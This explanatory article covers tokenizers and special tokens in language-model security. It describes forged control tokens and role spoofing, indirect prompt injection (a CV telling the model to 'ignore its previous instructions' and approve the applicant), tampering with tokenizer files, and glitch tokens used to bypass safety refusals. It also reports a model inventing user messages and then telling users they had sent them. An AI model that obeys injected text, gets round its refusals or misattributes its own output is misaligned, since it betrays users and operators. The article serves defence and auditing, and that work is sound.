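# Tokenizers and special tokens in language model security

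## How text becomes tokens and how tokens mark authority

A tokenizer is the program that turns text into the numbers a language model works on. It cuts a string into pieces called tokens, looks each one up in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and passes its number to the model. The model receives only these numbers, with no letters and no separate record of where a sentence came from. When a company uses a model in a chat window or lets it read email, the company's instructions, the user's question and any text the software fetched from the web all reach the model as one sequence of numbers.

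A few tokens, called special tokens, mark where one message ends and the next begins, and help to show whose message it is. Developers train models to give more weight to instructions from some speakers than from others, so an outsider who can insert a fake marker may be able to pass off their instructions as a more trusted speaker's. Securing a tokenizer requires checking the vocabulary for tokens the model never properly learned, preventing outsiders' text from becoming special tokens, and then getting the model to follow the boundaries set by the real ones.

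### Learning a vocabulary from text

Most current vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation models of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, but German speakers can always form new compounds (the paper's example is a single word for a sewage treatment plant). A model that has learned the parts of such a word may be able to translate it even if the full word never appeared in training.

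The algorithm starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the adjacent pair that occurs most often. Hugging Face's lesson *Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization* uses a toy corpus of five distinct words: "hug" ten times, "pug" five, "pun" twelve, "bun" four and "hugs" five. Counting the pairs in this corpus gives the following merges.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | Next most frequent | New token |
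|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u + g | 20 | p + u (17) | ug |
| 2 | u + n | 16 | h + ug (15) | un |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | p + un (12) | hug |
| 4 | p + un | 12 | p + ug and hug + s (5 each) | pun |

The pair counts change as merges proceed. The pair p + u starts at 17 and falls to 12 after the first merge, because the u in "pug" is now part of "ug". An engineer chooses the number of merges in advance, and the final vocabulary size equals the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

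To encode new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. It encodes "bug" as "b" and "ug", even though the corpus never contained the word. It can't encode "mug" because the toy vocabulary has no "m". Byte-level BPE avoids this problem by starting from the 256 possible values of a byte. Computers store all text as bytes, so every string has an encoding. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 uses byte-level BPE, and Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms* breaks down its 50,257 vocabulary entries into 256 bytes, 50,000 merges, and one end-of-text token.

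### Vectors, and tokens that people add by hand

A token's number only identifies a row in a table. The row holds the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token inside the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights, each with a table of 201,088 tokens and 2,880 numbers per token, or about 579 million numbers in total. A second table of the same size turns the model's output into a score for each token. Together, the two tables account for the 1.16 billion parameters that OpenAI lists under embedding and unembedding.

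A model learns a vector for each token during training, so a token that rarely appears in the training text gets a poorly trained vector. This is one source of the "glitch tokens" that make models misbehave.

GPT-2's vocabulary includes 50,000 merges chosen by frequency and an end-of-text marker that an engineer added by hand. An entry added this way is a special token. Its spelling is a label for programmers, and its meaning to the model comes from where developers put it during training. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's model family, lists 151,643 tokens from BPE and 151,646 in all. The extra three are special tokens that mark the end of a document, the start of a conversation turn and the end of a turn.

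A control token is a special or other added token that a conversation format uses to mark turns, roles, reasoning or tool results. Its number is a reserved id. Newer models have more control tokens. In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) found eight in the conversation format of Qwen3.8-27B. Only two of them are labeled "special" in the model's configuration files, so software that uses this label to identify control tokens would miss the other six.

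### A conversation as one stream

Programmers handle a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role that labels its source. The common roles are system (standing directions from whoever runs the application), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (results from functions the model can request). A chat template is a set of rules for formatting this list as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses that a chat is still only a sequence of tokens for the model to continue.

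Hugging Face's *Tool use* gives the example of a weather assistant. The system message includes an instruction to reply in the local unit, and the user asks for the temperature in Paris. The model cannot run functions, so it writes a request that names a function and its arguments. The surrounding program runs the function and appends the result, "22", to the list of messages with the tool role. The template then renders the whole list again.

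Under Qwen's template, the stream for this exchange starts with the control token that opens a turn, followed by the word "system" in ordinary text, a line break, the operator's directions (with descriptions of the available functions) and the control token that closes the turn. The question about Paris has the same frame with the word "user". The model's request has it with the word "assistant" and is also enclosed in a pair of tool-call tags. The template then puts the result, "22", between two tool-response tags inside a turn labelled "user", since tool results are "treated as special user messages" and have no role of their own. Finally, the template adds another opening token and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there.

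A tool result placed in the user's turn can be a harmless temperature reading, but it can also be a web page or a stranger's email, and then only a pair of tags separates the stranger's text from the user's. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a separate role for tools. These layouts are conventions, and each model learns its own during fine-tuning, the later training on conversations. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model but use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

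### One string, two encodings

Every control token has a spelling, and the spellings are public for an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The tokenizer's designers therefore have to decide what it should do when one of these spellings appears in a message.

*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Simon Willison, 2024) shows the two ways the tokenizer for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, can encode `<|assistant|>`, the marker that introduces the assistant's turn. With default settings, the tokenizer returned a single reserved id, 32001. With an option that splits special tokens, it returned six ids: 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. The id 29989 is the vertical bar, and 465 and 22137 together spell "assistant".

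A string can be tokenized in two ways that both decode to the same characters. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Qwen3, whose twelve-character turn-opening marker can reach the model as one reserved id or as six ordinary tokens. The incoming request, the served text and the audit log show the same string either way, so nobody can tell from the log which version the model received. But the model's input differs considerably. The reserved id maps to the one vector that appeared at every genuine turn boundary in the later stages of training, while the six ordinary ids map to vectors the model has seen in every other kind of text.

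The default produces the reserved id because common tokenizers, as Yang and colleagues explain, check a table of added tokens first and run BPE only on the remaining text. This conveniently lets a developer write an entire prompt, including the template, as one string. But the same function then processes both the template, which must be able to produce control tokens, and the messages, which should never produce them. If an outsider types a marker's spelling into a message, the tokenizer by default turns this forged boundary into a real one. Whoever runs the server still chooses how to encode the message, since the outsider supplies only characters.

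### Whose instructions count

Forged boundaries are a special case of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that the model was only supposed to process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate has instructed a system they have no access to. This is usually called indirect prompt injection.

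Developers have responded mainly by ranking the roles. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace and colleagues, compared models of the time to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, the level with unrestricted access to the machine. The paper proposed that models should follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages highest, followed by developer (the builder of the application), user, assistant and tool messages. OpenAI's API reference also puts system and developer instructions above the user's. It says messages with the assistant role are "presumed" to be the model's own earlier output, which is true only if the software that assembled the conversation assigned the roles correctly.

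The ranking resolves conflicts between roles, but the model can still use information from the lower-ranked ones. For example, it can use a shop's opening hours from a web page returned by a tool. If the page also contains a request for the user's address book, the model should treat that request as part of the page's content and continue with the user's task.

The role hierarchy depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) traces a model's deference to deliberate training on the hierarchy and to ordinary conversation data, which reinforces the habit incidentally because the replies nearly always follow the system message. The paper concludes, persuasively, that correct labelling is a security requirement, since even a model that ranked its roles perfectly would give full weight to a stranger's sentence if the token stream presented it as the operator's. Passing text off as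 coming from a more privileged role is called role spoofing. On several open models, injected instructions succeed far more often inside forged role boundaries than without them.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in August 2024 compared the default treatment of special tokens to SQL injection. In that attack, a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's entry into SQL, the language that databases read. If the entry contains the punctuation that ends a text value, the database runs the rest of the entry as a command. Karpathy's example was an injected command that deletes a whole table.

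The comparison describes the tokenizer almost exactly. Control marks and data share one channel and one routine reads both, so data that contains the spelling of a control mark can be read as one. The fix also has the same form. Database programmers use parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command first and supply the visitor's entry separately, so that the database never reads the entry as a command. Karpathy wanted the equivalent for models, in which separate code inserts the control tokens and the encoding function never recognises them in a string. He roughly guessed that about half of the code then in use had some related bug.

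Yang and colleagues regard this as the one part of prompt injection that admits a guarantee, and they state the condition precisely. Let *E* be the function that encodes message text and *C* the set of reserved ids that the template uses. The channel is unforgeable when

*E*(*t*) ∩ *C* = ∅ for every text *t* that an attacker could choose.

A standard tokenizer fails on the simplest *t* there is, the spelling of a control token.

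The comparison with a database holds only until the numbers reach the model. A database parser follows its grammar, so no wording of a visitor's entry can turn a bound value into a command. A language model predicts the next token from everything in the stream, and training makes it more likely to obey the operator, but no mechanism enforces this. The hidden sentence in the CV contains no control token, so even a perfect encoder would pass it through unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that a simple rule would reliably identify the current role, which is to find the most recent genuine control token and read the role that follows it. Yet models often mistake a forged turn for a real one, even when its markers arrive as ordinary text.

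David C considers the comparison dangerous for this reason. A developer who believes it will look for a prompt equivalent of the parameterised query, and David C thinks there may never be one. The article advises limiting what the surrounding system can do when the model goes wrong. Its claim that models make no distinction at all between data and instructions is too strong for chat models, because reserved ids mark that distinction and training teaches models to give them weight. The advice still holds, because training doesn't guarantee that a model will respect the distinction. Karpathy's comparison is useful for writing an encoder, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a model will do with the resulting tokens.

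### Three attackers

Whether a tokenizer is safe depends on what the attacker can change. The most common attacker controls text. Yang and colleagues assume that this attacker chooses the wording of one message, or of a document that the software places into one, and knows the template and every control token in it, so keeping these secret gives no protection. Zhan and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who writes a single tool result and has no influence on the system message, the user's task or the server's settings. Job applicants, email senders and owners of web pages all fit this description, and the condition on *E* and *C* defends against them.

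Some serving software accepts a prompt as a list of token ids instead of text, a feature that Zhan and colleagues used in their experiments. If an operator leaves this input open to strangers, an attacker can send the reserved id for a new turn directly, without having to forge anything. The encoder doesn't run on this input, which is why Yang and colleagues consider that no defence in the tokenizer can stop such callers. The operator has to close the input or reject reserved ids that arrive through it.

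The third attacker can edit the tokenizer's files. NVIDIA notes that a tokenizer typically loads from a plain-text JSON file in a local cache or a public repository. Anyone with write access to that file can map any string to any token. In NVIDIA's example, the instruction is "deny all unauthorized users", and a changed entry could give "deny" the id of another word. Edits can also change the model's output. The security company HiddenLayer showed that replacing one string in the vocabulary can alter the commands and web addresses a model produces, and can insert tool calls without any visible sign. The weights stay unchanged, so an integrity check that covers only the weights will pass.

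## Finding tokens the model never learned

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found the best-known glitch token by accident. They were grouping the embeddings of GPT models into clusters of similar tokens and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings kept coming up, including "TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint" and "SolidGoldMagikarp", though they had nothing to do with the clusters. Many of these tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings in the vocabulary.

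Rumbelow and Watkins found no explanation in a web search, so they tried ChatGPT. When they asked it to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute", and it repeated "TheNitromeFan" as "182". The GPT-3 model davinci-instruct-beta replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words letter by letter, and answered one request with "You're a jerk." It also gave different answers to the same prompt at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token, so it should give the same answer each time. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that several answers were almost equally probable and that tiny rounding errors changed which one the model picked.

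They then had davinci-instruct-beta repeat every token in the vocabulary, and passed the few thousand suspects to ChatGPT in lists of 50. That left 374 tokens, of which they judged about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused ones were often word endings such as "ysics", which ChatGPT repeated as "physics". ChatGPT had clearly learned something about that string and failed only to output it on its own. There is still no agreement on whether such tokens belong on the list, so published counts differ enormously.

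The likely cause is that OpenAI built the tokenizer and the model from different text. Many of the strings appeared to come from the back ends of shopping sites, Reddit threads and the logs of online games. If the tokenizer's text included that material, strings that recurred often in it would have become tokens. The model's training text was more heavily curated, so those strings may rarely have appeared in it. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this only as a partial explanation, but later audits have supported it well.

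### Sorting the vocabulary

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) turned the search into a routine audit that starts from a model's files. They look for under-trained tokens, which rarely or never appeared in the model's training data, whether or not they are known to cause problems. The first step uses only the tokenizer and sets aside tokens that an automatic prompt can't test.

Some of these entries hold only part of a character. Computers store most characters outside the English alphabet as two to four bytes, and byte-level BPE can produce a token that covers only some of those bytes. Other entries are unreachable, meaning no text ever produces them. To find these, an auditor decodes a token into its string, encodes the string again and checks whether the result is the same token ID.

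Unreachable tokens, which no input text can produce, usually point to a configuration mistake. Cohere's Command R models had more than 1,400 manually added emoji tokens that were unreachable and clearly untrained. In Google's Gemma, the tokenizer split up HTML tags before it could match them to their reserved tokens, and the Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. An attacker can use an unreachable token only by sending token ids directly. Because some callers can do this, a security review should still list these tokens, even though the rest of the audit skips them.

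AI21's Jamba had 1,542 untrained special tokens. Such tokens are often deliberate, since developers reserve spare slots and some later turn them into delimiters. It is more worrying that tokens such as the mask marker, which should have been untrained, often showed signs of training. Land and Bartolo suspect that code repositories and guides to language models spell these markers out, and that tokenizers converted the text into the real tokens. They also found that the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a family of coding models, had no entry for one byte value and substituted the end-of-text token wherever that byte occurred. A document containing that byte could therefore produce a special token even if nobody had written the token out.

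### Scoring the remaining tokens

The next step is to rank the remaining tokens by a score computed from their embeddings. The right score depends on whether the model has separate input and output embedding tables, like gpt-oss, or "tied" embeddings, a single table for both.

With separate tables, the auditor can use the length, or norm, of a token's input vector *a*:

‖*a*‖ = √(*a*₁² + *a*₂² + … + *a*ₙ²)

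Each training step uses the input vectors of only the tokens in that step's text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step. If a token never occurs in training, only weight decay changes its input vector, so the vector drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, the vector stays at its starting value, which is typically also small.

This reasoning fails for tied embeddings, because the model scores every token in the vocabulary each time it makes a prediction. Training then adjusts every row, including the rows of tokens that never appear. Since those tokens are never the right answer, training pushes them all the same way, and their vectors end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo find that direction by averaging the output vectors of a set *R* of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholder entries:

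*u* = (1/|*R*|) Σ *b*ᵢ, summed over every token *i* in *R*

They then measure how far each token's output vector *b* points away from *u*, using the cosine distance:

*d*(*b*, *u*) = 1 − (*b* · *u*) / (‖*b*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers each, and two known unused tokens were at (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, −0.1). Their average *u* is (1, 0). A candidate at (2, 0.2) and an ordinary token at (0.3, 1.2) score as follows.

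| Token | *b* · *u* | ‖*b*‖ | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate (2, 0.2) | 2.0 | 2.010 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Ordinary (0.3, 1.2) | 0.3 | 1.237 | 0.243 | 0.757 |

The candidate points almost exactly along *u*, so it ranks near the top of the list of suspect tokens. Its vector is also longer than the ordinary token's, so an auditor who ranked this model's tokens by norm, shortest first, would have suspected the ordinary token instead.

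Using either score requires some knowledge of how the developer trained the model. The Allen Institute for AI trained the first version of its open model OLMo without weight decay on the embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output-based score even though the model's input and output embedding tables were separate. The cosine score also requires someone to pick reference tokens by hand. Tokens for byte values that never occur in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, are a convenient choice.

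### Confirming the suspects

A low score suggests that a token is under-trained, and the last step is to check by prompting the model with it. Land and Bartolo tested the lowest-scoring 2% of each vocabulary with three repetitive prompts. One describes a device that copies its input and shows many successful trials before the final one. A model is almost certain to repeat an ordinary token when given a prompt like that. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% on all three prompts.

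Land and Bartolo could check the whole procedure on OLMo because its developers supplied counts of how often each token had occurred in training. The scores for OLMo v1.7 tracked those counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191. Prompting only the 993 tokens in the top 2% had confirmed 175 (the paper's main results table gives 178), or about 92% of the full total with a fiftieth of the prompts. But more than 800 of the 993 tokens were usable, so an auditor shouldn't block tokens on the score alone.

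The prompts can also give misleading results, especially for the control tokens that matter most in security. A marker that developers place only at the start of the input may be thoroughly trained and still have almost no chance of appearing in the output, so its embedding is a better guide. For example, the embedding of Jamba's start-of-text marker shows that the token appeared in training, but its highest output probability across the prompts was about one in a hundred million.

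### The same vocabulary on different data

If mismatched data causes the problem, one vocabulary should work well for some models and badly for others. Land and Bartolo's results include two groups of models that share a tokenizer.

| Model | Tokenizer | Embeddings | Confirmed | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | tied | 67 | 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | separate | 103 | 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | separate | 200 | 999 |
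| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | separate | 10 | 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | separate | 175 | 993 |

GPT-J has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", which passes the test in GPT-2. Land and Bartolo think this is because GPT-J's training data differed more from the text used to train the tokenizer. They chose GPT-2's candidates by cosine distance and GPT-J's by norm, but that probably explains little of the gap. When they tried five scores on OLMo, the number of confirmed tokens stayed between 175 and 179, and on Mistral 7B it ranged from 53 to 63.

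GPT-NeoX and OLMo make a better comparison because both have separate tables. The GPT-NeoX developers trained their tokenizer and model on the same dataset, and only ten tokens failed. OLMo's developers reused that tokenizer but trained their model on different data, and 175 failed. Reusing another model's tokenizer is convenient, but it can bring in tokens that the new model never learns.

Training the tokenizer on the same data as the model doesn't remove every undertrained token. BPE keeps the pieces of a merge after joining them, so the GPT-2 vocabulary has both "TheNitrome" and "TheNitromeFan", even though the shorter string seldom occurs alone. A single document can also create a token, because BPE counts how often a pair occurs, regardless of how many documents contain it. Using the published training data for StarCoder2's tokenizer, Land and Bartolo traced several Swiss German tokens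 to one file of solutions for a Wordle game.

### Faster searches

Other methods look for glitch tokens by their effects and try to avoid prompting the model with every token in its vocabulary. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) noticed that glitch tokens tend to lie near one another in the embedding space, and used this pattern to build a tool called GlitchHunter. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides this network into clusters and tests a 5% sample from each. Only clusters with enough glitch tokens in their samples go into the next round, and the process stops when a round removes nothing.

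On eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens that GlitchHunter reported were real glitch tokens by the paper's tests, but it found only 63.20% of those that existed. Its per-model times average about 83 minutes, against 365 for a full sweep. (The paper gives an average of 73 minutes, which doesn't match its own figures.) For a security check, the time saved doesn't seem worth the missed tokens, because an attacker needs only one of them and a developer can usually spare six hours for a full sweep before releasing a model.

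*GlitchProber* (2024) uses a model's activations, the values its intermediate layers compute as it processes a token. The tool tests a small sample of tokens and uses a simple classifier to screen the rest of the vocabulary. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 on five open models.

A newer approach drops the assumption that glitch tokens share a recognisable pattern inside the model. Wu (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, searches for tokens that leave a model most uncertain about what comes next. The measure is entropy:

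*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over every possible next token

A model's entropy is 0 bits when it is certain of the next token and 10 bits when it spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 tokens. To decide which nearby tokens to try next, GlitchMiner uses gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the entropy. Wu reports that GlitchMiner was more accurate than earlier methods and needed fewer queries on ten models from five families.

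GlitchHunter can miss a glitch token that lies far from the others. GlitchMiner should have more trouble when a model is confidently wrong. ChatGPT, for example, reliably answered "distribute" over many attempts, which suggests that its entropy was low even though the token was bad. Both tools, like Land and Bartolo's audit, need access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't run any of them on a closed model.

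### Why the counts differ so much

Land and Bartolo typically confirm between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a test that yields far higher numbers. The model must repeat a token, spell it character by character and count its characters, and the token is a glitch token if the model fails any of the three tasks. Li and colleagues had used the same tasks in 2024. In a later paper, *GlitchPatch* (2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues ran GlitchQuiz on the full vocabularies of ten models. The share of glitch tokens ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B, with Llama-3.1-8B at 17.17%.

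Land and Bartolo had audited the previous version of that model, Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The results depend heavily on the definition.

| A token counts if the model… | Model | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives it under 1% probability in every repetition prompt (top 2% tested) | Llama 3 8B | 556 | 0.43% |
| fails to repeat it exactly | Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 9.1% |
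| fails to repeat or spell it | Llama-3.1-8B | 16,579 | 12.9% |
| fails to repeat, spell or count it | Llama-3.1-8B | 22,026 | 17.17% |

Language models' known weakness at counting letters doesn't explain most of the flagged tokens. Dropping the counting task removes only a quarter of the Llama tokens, and repetition alone still flags 9.1% of the vocabulary, about twenty times the share in the older audit.

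Most of that remaining gap probably comes from the pass mark. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%. Land and Bartolo would count the token as normal, because 30% is far above their 1% limit. GlitchQuiz checks only the answer the model gives, which is wrong, so it counts the token as a glitch. Land and Bartolo's prompts also make the task easier by showing the model many successful repetitions first.

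Their audit prompts for only 2% of a vocabulary, so it can't find more failures than that. This limit hardly mattered for OLMo, where testing every token raised the number of failures only from 175 to 191, or 0.4% of the tokens tested. It mattered more for Qwen1.5 32B, an older Alibaba model, where 2,450 of the 2,966 suspect tokens (83%) failed, so there were very likely more beyond the cut-off.

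The spelling and counting tasks also measure whether a model knows a token's spelling, which it has to learn from other text because it never sees the letters. It may therefore use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the failures depend on the token and aren't just a general weakness. This shows that some tokens are harder than others, but not that the hard ones are under-trained. The letters in long tokens, for example, are harder to count however often the model has seen them.

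The longer list is still useful. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 glitch tokens for each of five models and tested the models on three tasks closer to practical use: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task on 70.7% of the tokens. One model correctly described an icon library when asked about "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the space was missing and the name became a single token. Such errors matter to anyone whose product names or database fields contain a glitch token.

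Tang and colleagues also present glitch tokens as a way to bypass safety training. *GlitchPatch* reports that models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests with glitch tokens inserted. In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, the average before any repair was 96.36%. The two figures are too far apart to support a general estimate of the risk, but they give developers a reason to include glitch tokens in safety tests. The group reported its findings to nine model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

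Both lists are useful to a security team. The short one contains entries that the model has barely learned, which are candidates for removal or blocking. The long one covers 17% of the vocabulary, including ordinary word fragments such as "rastructure", so blocking all of it is impractical, but it is a good source of test cases. Each list applies to only one model. Li and colleagues found that the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2 shared only about a third of their combined glitch tokens, even though they have the same tokenizer.

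### Glitch tokens in current models

Without access to the weights, a tester can only observe how a model handles a suspicious string. In 2024 Land and Bartolo asked closed models to reformat a list of strings in Python code without changing any of them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o garbled many strings that are under-trained in open models with the same tokenizer. GPT-4o's new tokenizer removed those problem tokens but introduced others, several of which seemed to come from Chinese advertisements. Some suspicious strings caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which also had a new tokenizer.

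The evidence for newer closed models is weaker than it looks. *GlitchPatch* states that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cites one online report for each. The GPT-5 citation is a 2025 LessWrong post by Lennart Finke, *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*. The post starts from gpt-oss, whose embeddings anyone can download and examine. Tokens that are under-trained in gpt-oss are plausible candidates in other OpenAI models, but they need testing in each one, because even models that share a tokenizer can differ in which tokens are under-trained.

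The GPT-6 citation is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum about ChatGPT repeating tokens in an endless loop. Glitch tokens can cause such loops, and Land and Bartolo saw them in older OpenAI models. Loops also have other causes, so a loop alone doesn't show that a particular vocabulary entry is at fault.

*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) describes a different problem in Claude Opus 5. When a short message appeared to introduce more text and then stopped, the model often wrote the missing part instead of asking for it, inventing user messages, stories and whole conversations. When users asked about this text, the model replied that they had sent it. The post suggests that the model was behaving like a base model, which has had no chat training and continues whatever document it is given. Several readers had trouble reproducing the effect in the Claude app, while others reproduced it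 through the API.

The blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) reports a closely related effect, measured in July 2026 with 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 to Anthropic's own API. The trigger is a fragment of document formatting with no document attached. Ten identical calls produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens. When the message broke off after the word "post" in a document header, some replies continued the user's text as if the turn had not ended, starting with "_id" or "_title" to form "post_id" or "post_title".

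Under-trained tokens are a poor explanation for this behaviour, because several different formatting marks triggered it and they are among the most common strings on the web. The effect also depended on the rest of the prompt. With no system message, the model wrote a document in 7 to 10 of every 12 calls. After the blogger added a line telling it that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it did so in none of 24 calls. Austin's Nerdy Things attributes the behaviour to confusion about where the text ends and the conversation begins. That explanation fits these results much better, and an audit of the vocabulary would not have found the problem.

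*GlitchPatch*'s tests of open models are the firmest evidence that glitch tokens persist. Among recent models, Qwen3.8-27B failed to repeat 16,884 of its tokens exactly (6.8% of its vocabulary), and Gemma-4-31B failed on 21,740 (8.3%). Many of these are probably awkward fragments like "ysics" rather than tokens the models barely learned. Land and Bartolo's stricter test could separate the two groups, and anyone can run it on these models because their weights are public.

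## Repairing glitch tokens or preventing them

Whether thousands of glitch tokens are worth repairing depends on the harm they do, and the best-documented harm is wrong answers. Tang and colleagues gave five models practical tasks in which every input contained a glitch token, and average accuracy was 45.2%. When they replaced as many of the glitch tokens as they could with other tokens that spell the same characters, accuracy rose to 67.8%. The text and the models stayed the same, so the glitch tokens must have caused the difference.

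Glitch tokens have little effect in ordinary prompts. Across four standard benchmarks and ten models, 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token. The researchers had replacements for 489 of these cases, and using them changed only seven results, improving five and worsening two. Glitch tokens mainly cause errors when the answer depends on the token's exact string, which is rare in a maths problem.

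There is also good evidence that models corrupt these strings. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* shows GPT-4 turning a Reddit username into "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3-0324, an open model with 685 billion parameters, to repeat "Azalera" and got "saysay". Tang and colleagues, and Land and Bartolo, warn that such errors could break other software that receives the string. This is plausible for an agent that copies a filename into a command, but neither team tested a complete system of that kind.

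The claim that glitch tokens make models worse at following instructions has the least evidence. *GlitchPatch* cites earlier work for it and measures only how models respond to harmful requests. Replacing the glitch tokens cut the share of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%. Glitch tokens can therefore weaken refusals, but this test doesn't show whether they make a model more likely to ignore its operator's other instructions.

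### Before training

Glitch tokens are easiest to deal with before the model is trained. Land and Bartolo recommend training the tokenizer on text that represents the model's training data, and cleaning both in the same way as users' input. Even small differences can leave tokens under-trained. Many of the under-trained tokens in Mistral's models are punctuation followed by a carriage return, an invisible character that some systems put at the end of a line. Land and Bartolo also suggest limiting how much a single document can add to a pair's count, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run.

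Developers often reuse an existing tokenizer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the *gpt-oss* vocabulary extends the one used by GPT-4o and o4-mini. Meta built the Llama 3 vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to an older OpenAI vocabulary, and Llama 3 shares many under-trained tokens with other models that use that OpenAI vocabulary. More training data may help, since Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1,020 in version 0.3.

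A developer who finds bad entries early can also prune them. The tokenizer then splits those strings into smaller pieces, which the model learns from the start. The freed slots can hold more common strings. But BPE builds long tokens out of shorter ones, so removing a fragment can make a useful longer token unreachable. The developer should check again for unreachable tokens after pruning.

Byte-level models go further. They read raw bytes without merging them, so they have no learned vocabulary. Valid UTF-8 text uses 243 of the 256 byte values, so very few entries can go untrained. However, the same text takes more tokens. "Infrastructure" is one token in Qwen3.8-27B and would be fourteen in a byte-level model. Land and Bartolo wrote in 2024 that this typically makes models significantly slower, that specialised architectures can compensate, and that few developers had adopted the approach.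 The ten models that Tang and colleagues tested in 2026 all use BPE.

### With access to the weights

Fine-tuning a trained model on the tokens it gets wrong is the obvious repair, but it can damage the model's other abilities. *GlitchProber* fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 3,000 examples of repeating a token. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Its success rate on a set of programming problems fell from 12.9% to 0.9%.

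GlitchProber corrects a model's activations as it runs, without changing its weights. In later layers (19 to 28 of Llama 2's 32), it finds neurons that are active for over 99% of a sample of normal tokens and neurons that are inactive for all of them. When a known glitch token appears in the input, the tool raises the activations of the first group and divides those of the second, by amounts based on the average difference between normal and glitch tokens. This repaired 50.06% of glitch tokens on average across five models. It also lowered Llama 2's MMLU score to 41.7%, a much smaller loss than fine-tuning caused.

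GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, changes the glitch token's embedding without training. In the version they later used for comparison, it blends the token's vector with those of one to ten normal neighbours. The edited model runs at its original speed. The blend may be easier for the model to process but still not give it the right spelling, because the neighbours stand for other strings. The original paper reports that GlitchEdit cut the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. In the *GlitchPatch* test, it cut the rate from 23.4% to 8.8%.

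GlitchCleaner adds a small trainable branch to some of the model's layers, using a common technique called LoRA. If *W* is one of the original weight matrices, the model uses

*W*′ = *W* + λ(α/*r*)*AB*

Here *A* and *B* are thin matrices trained to produce correct answers, *r* sets their size, and α sets the strength of the correction. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so other prompts run through the original model. The branches increase the parameter count by less than 0.1%, and average scores on MMLU and a maths benchmark barely changed. One security drawback is that a single glitch token switches on the branch for the whole prompt, so anyone whose text reaches the model can activate it.

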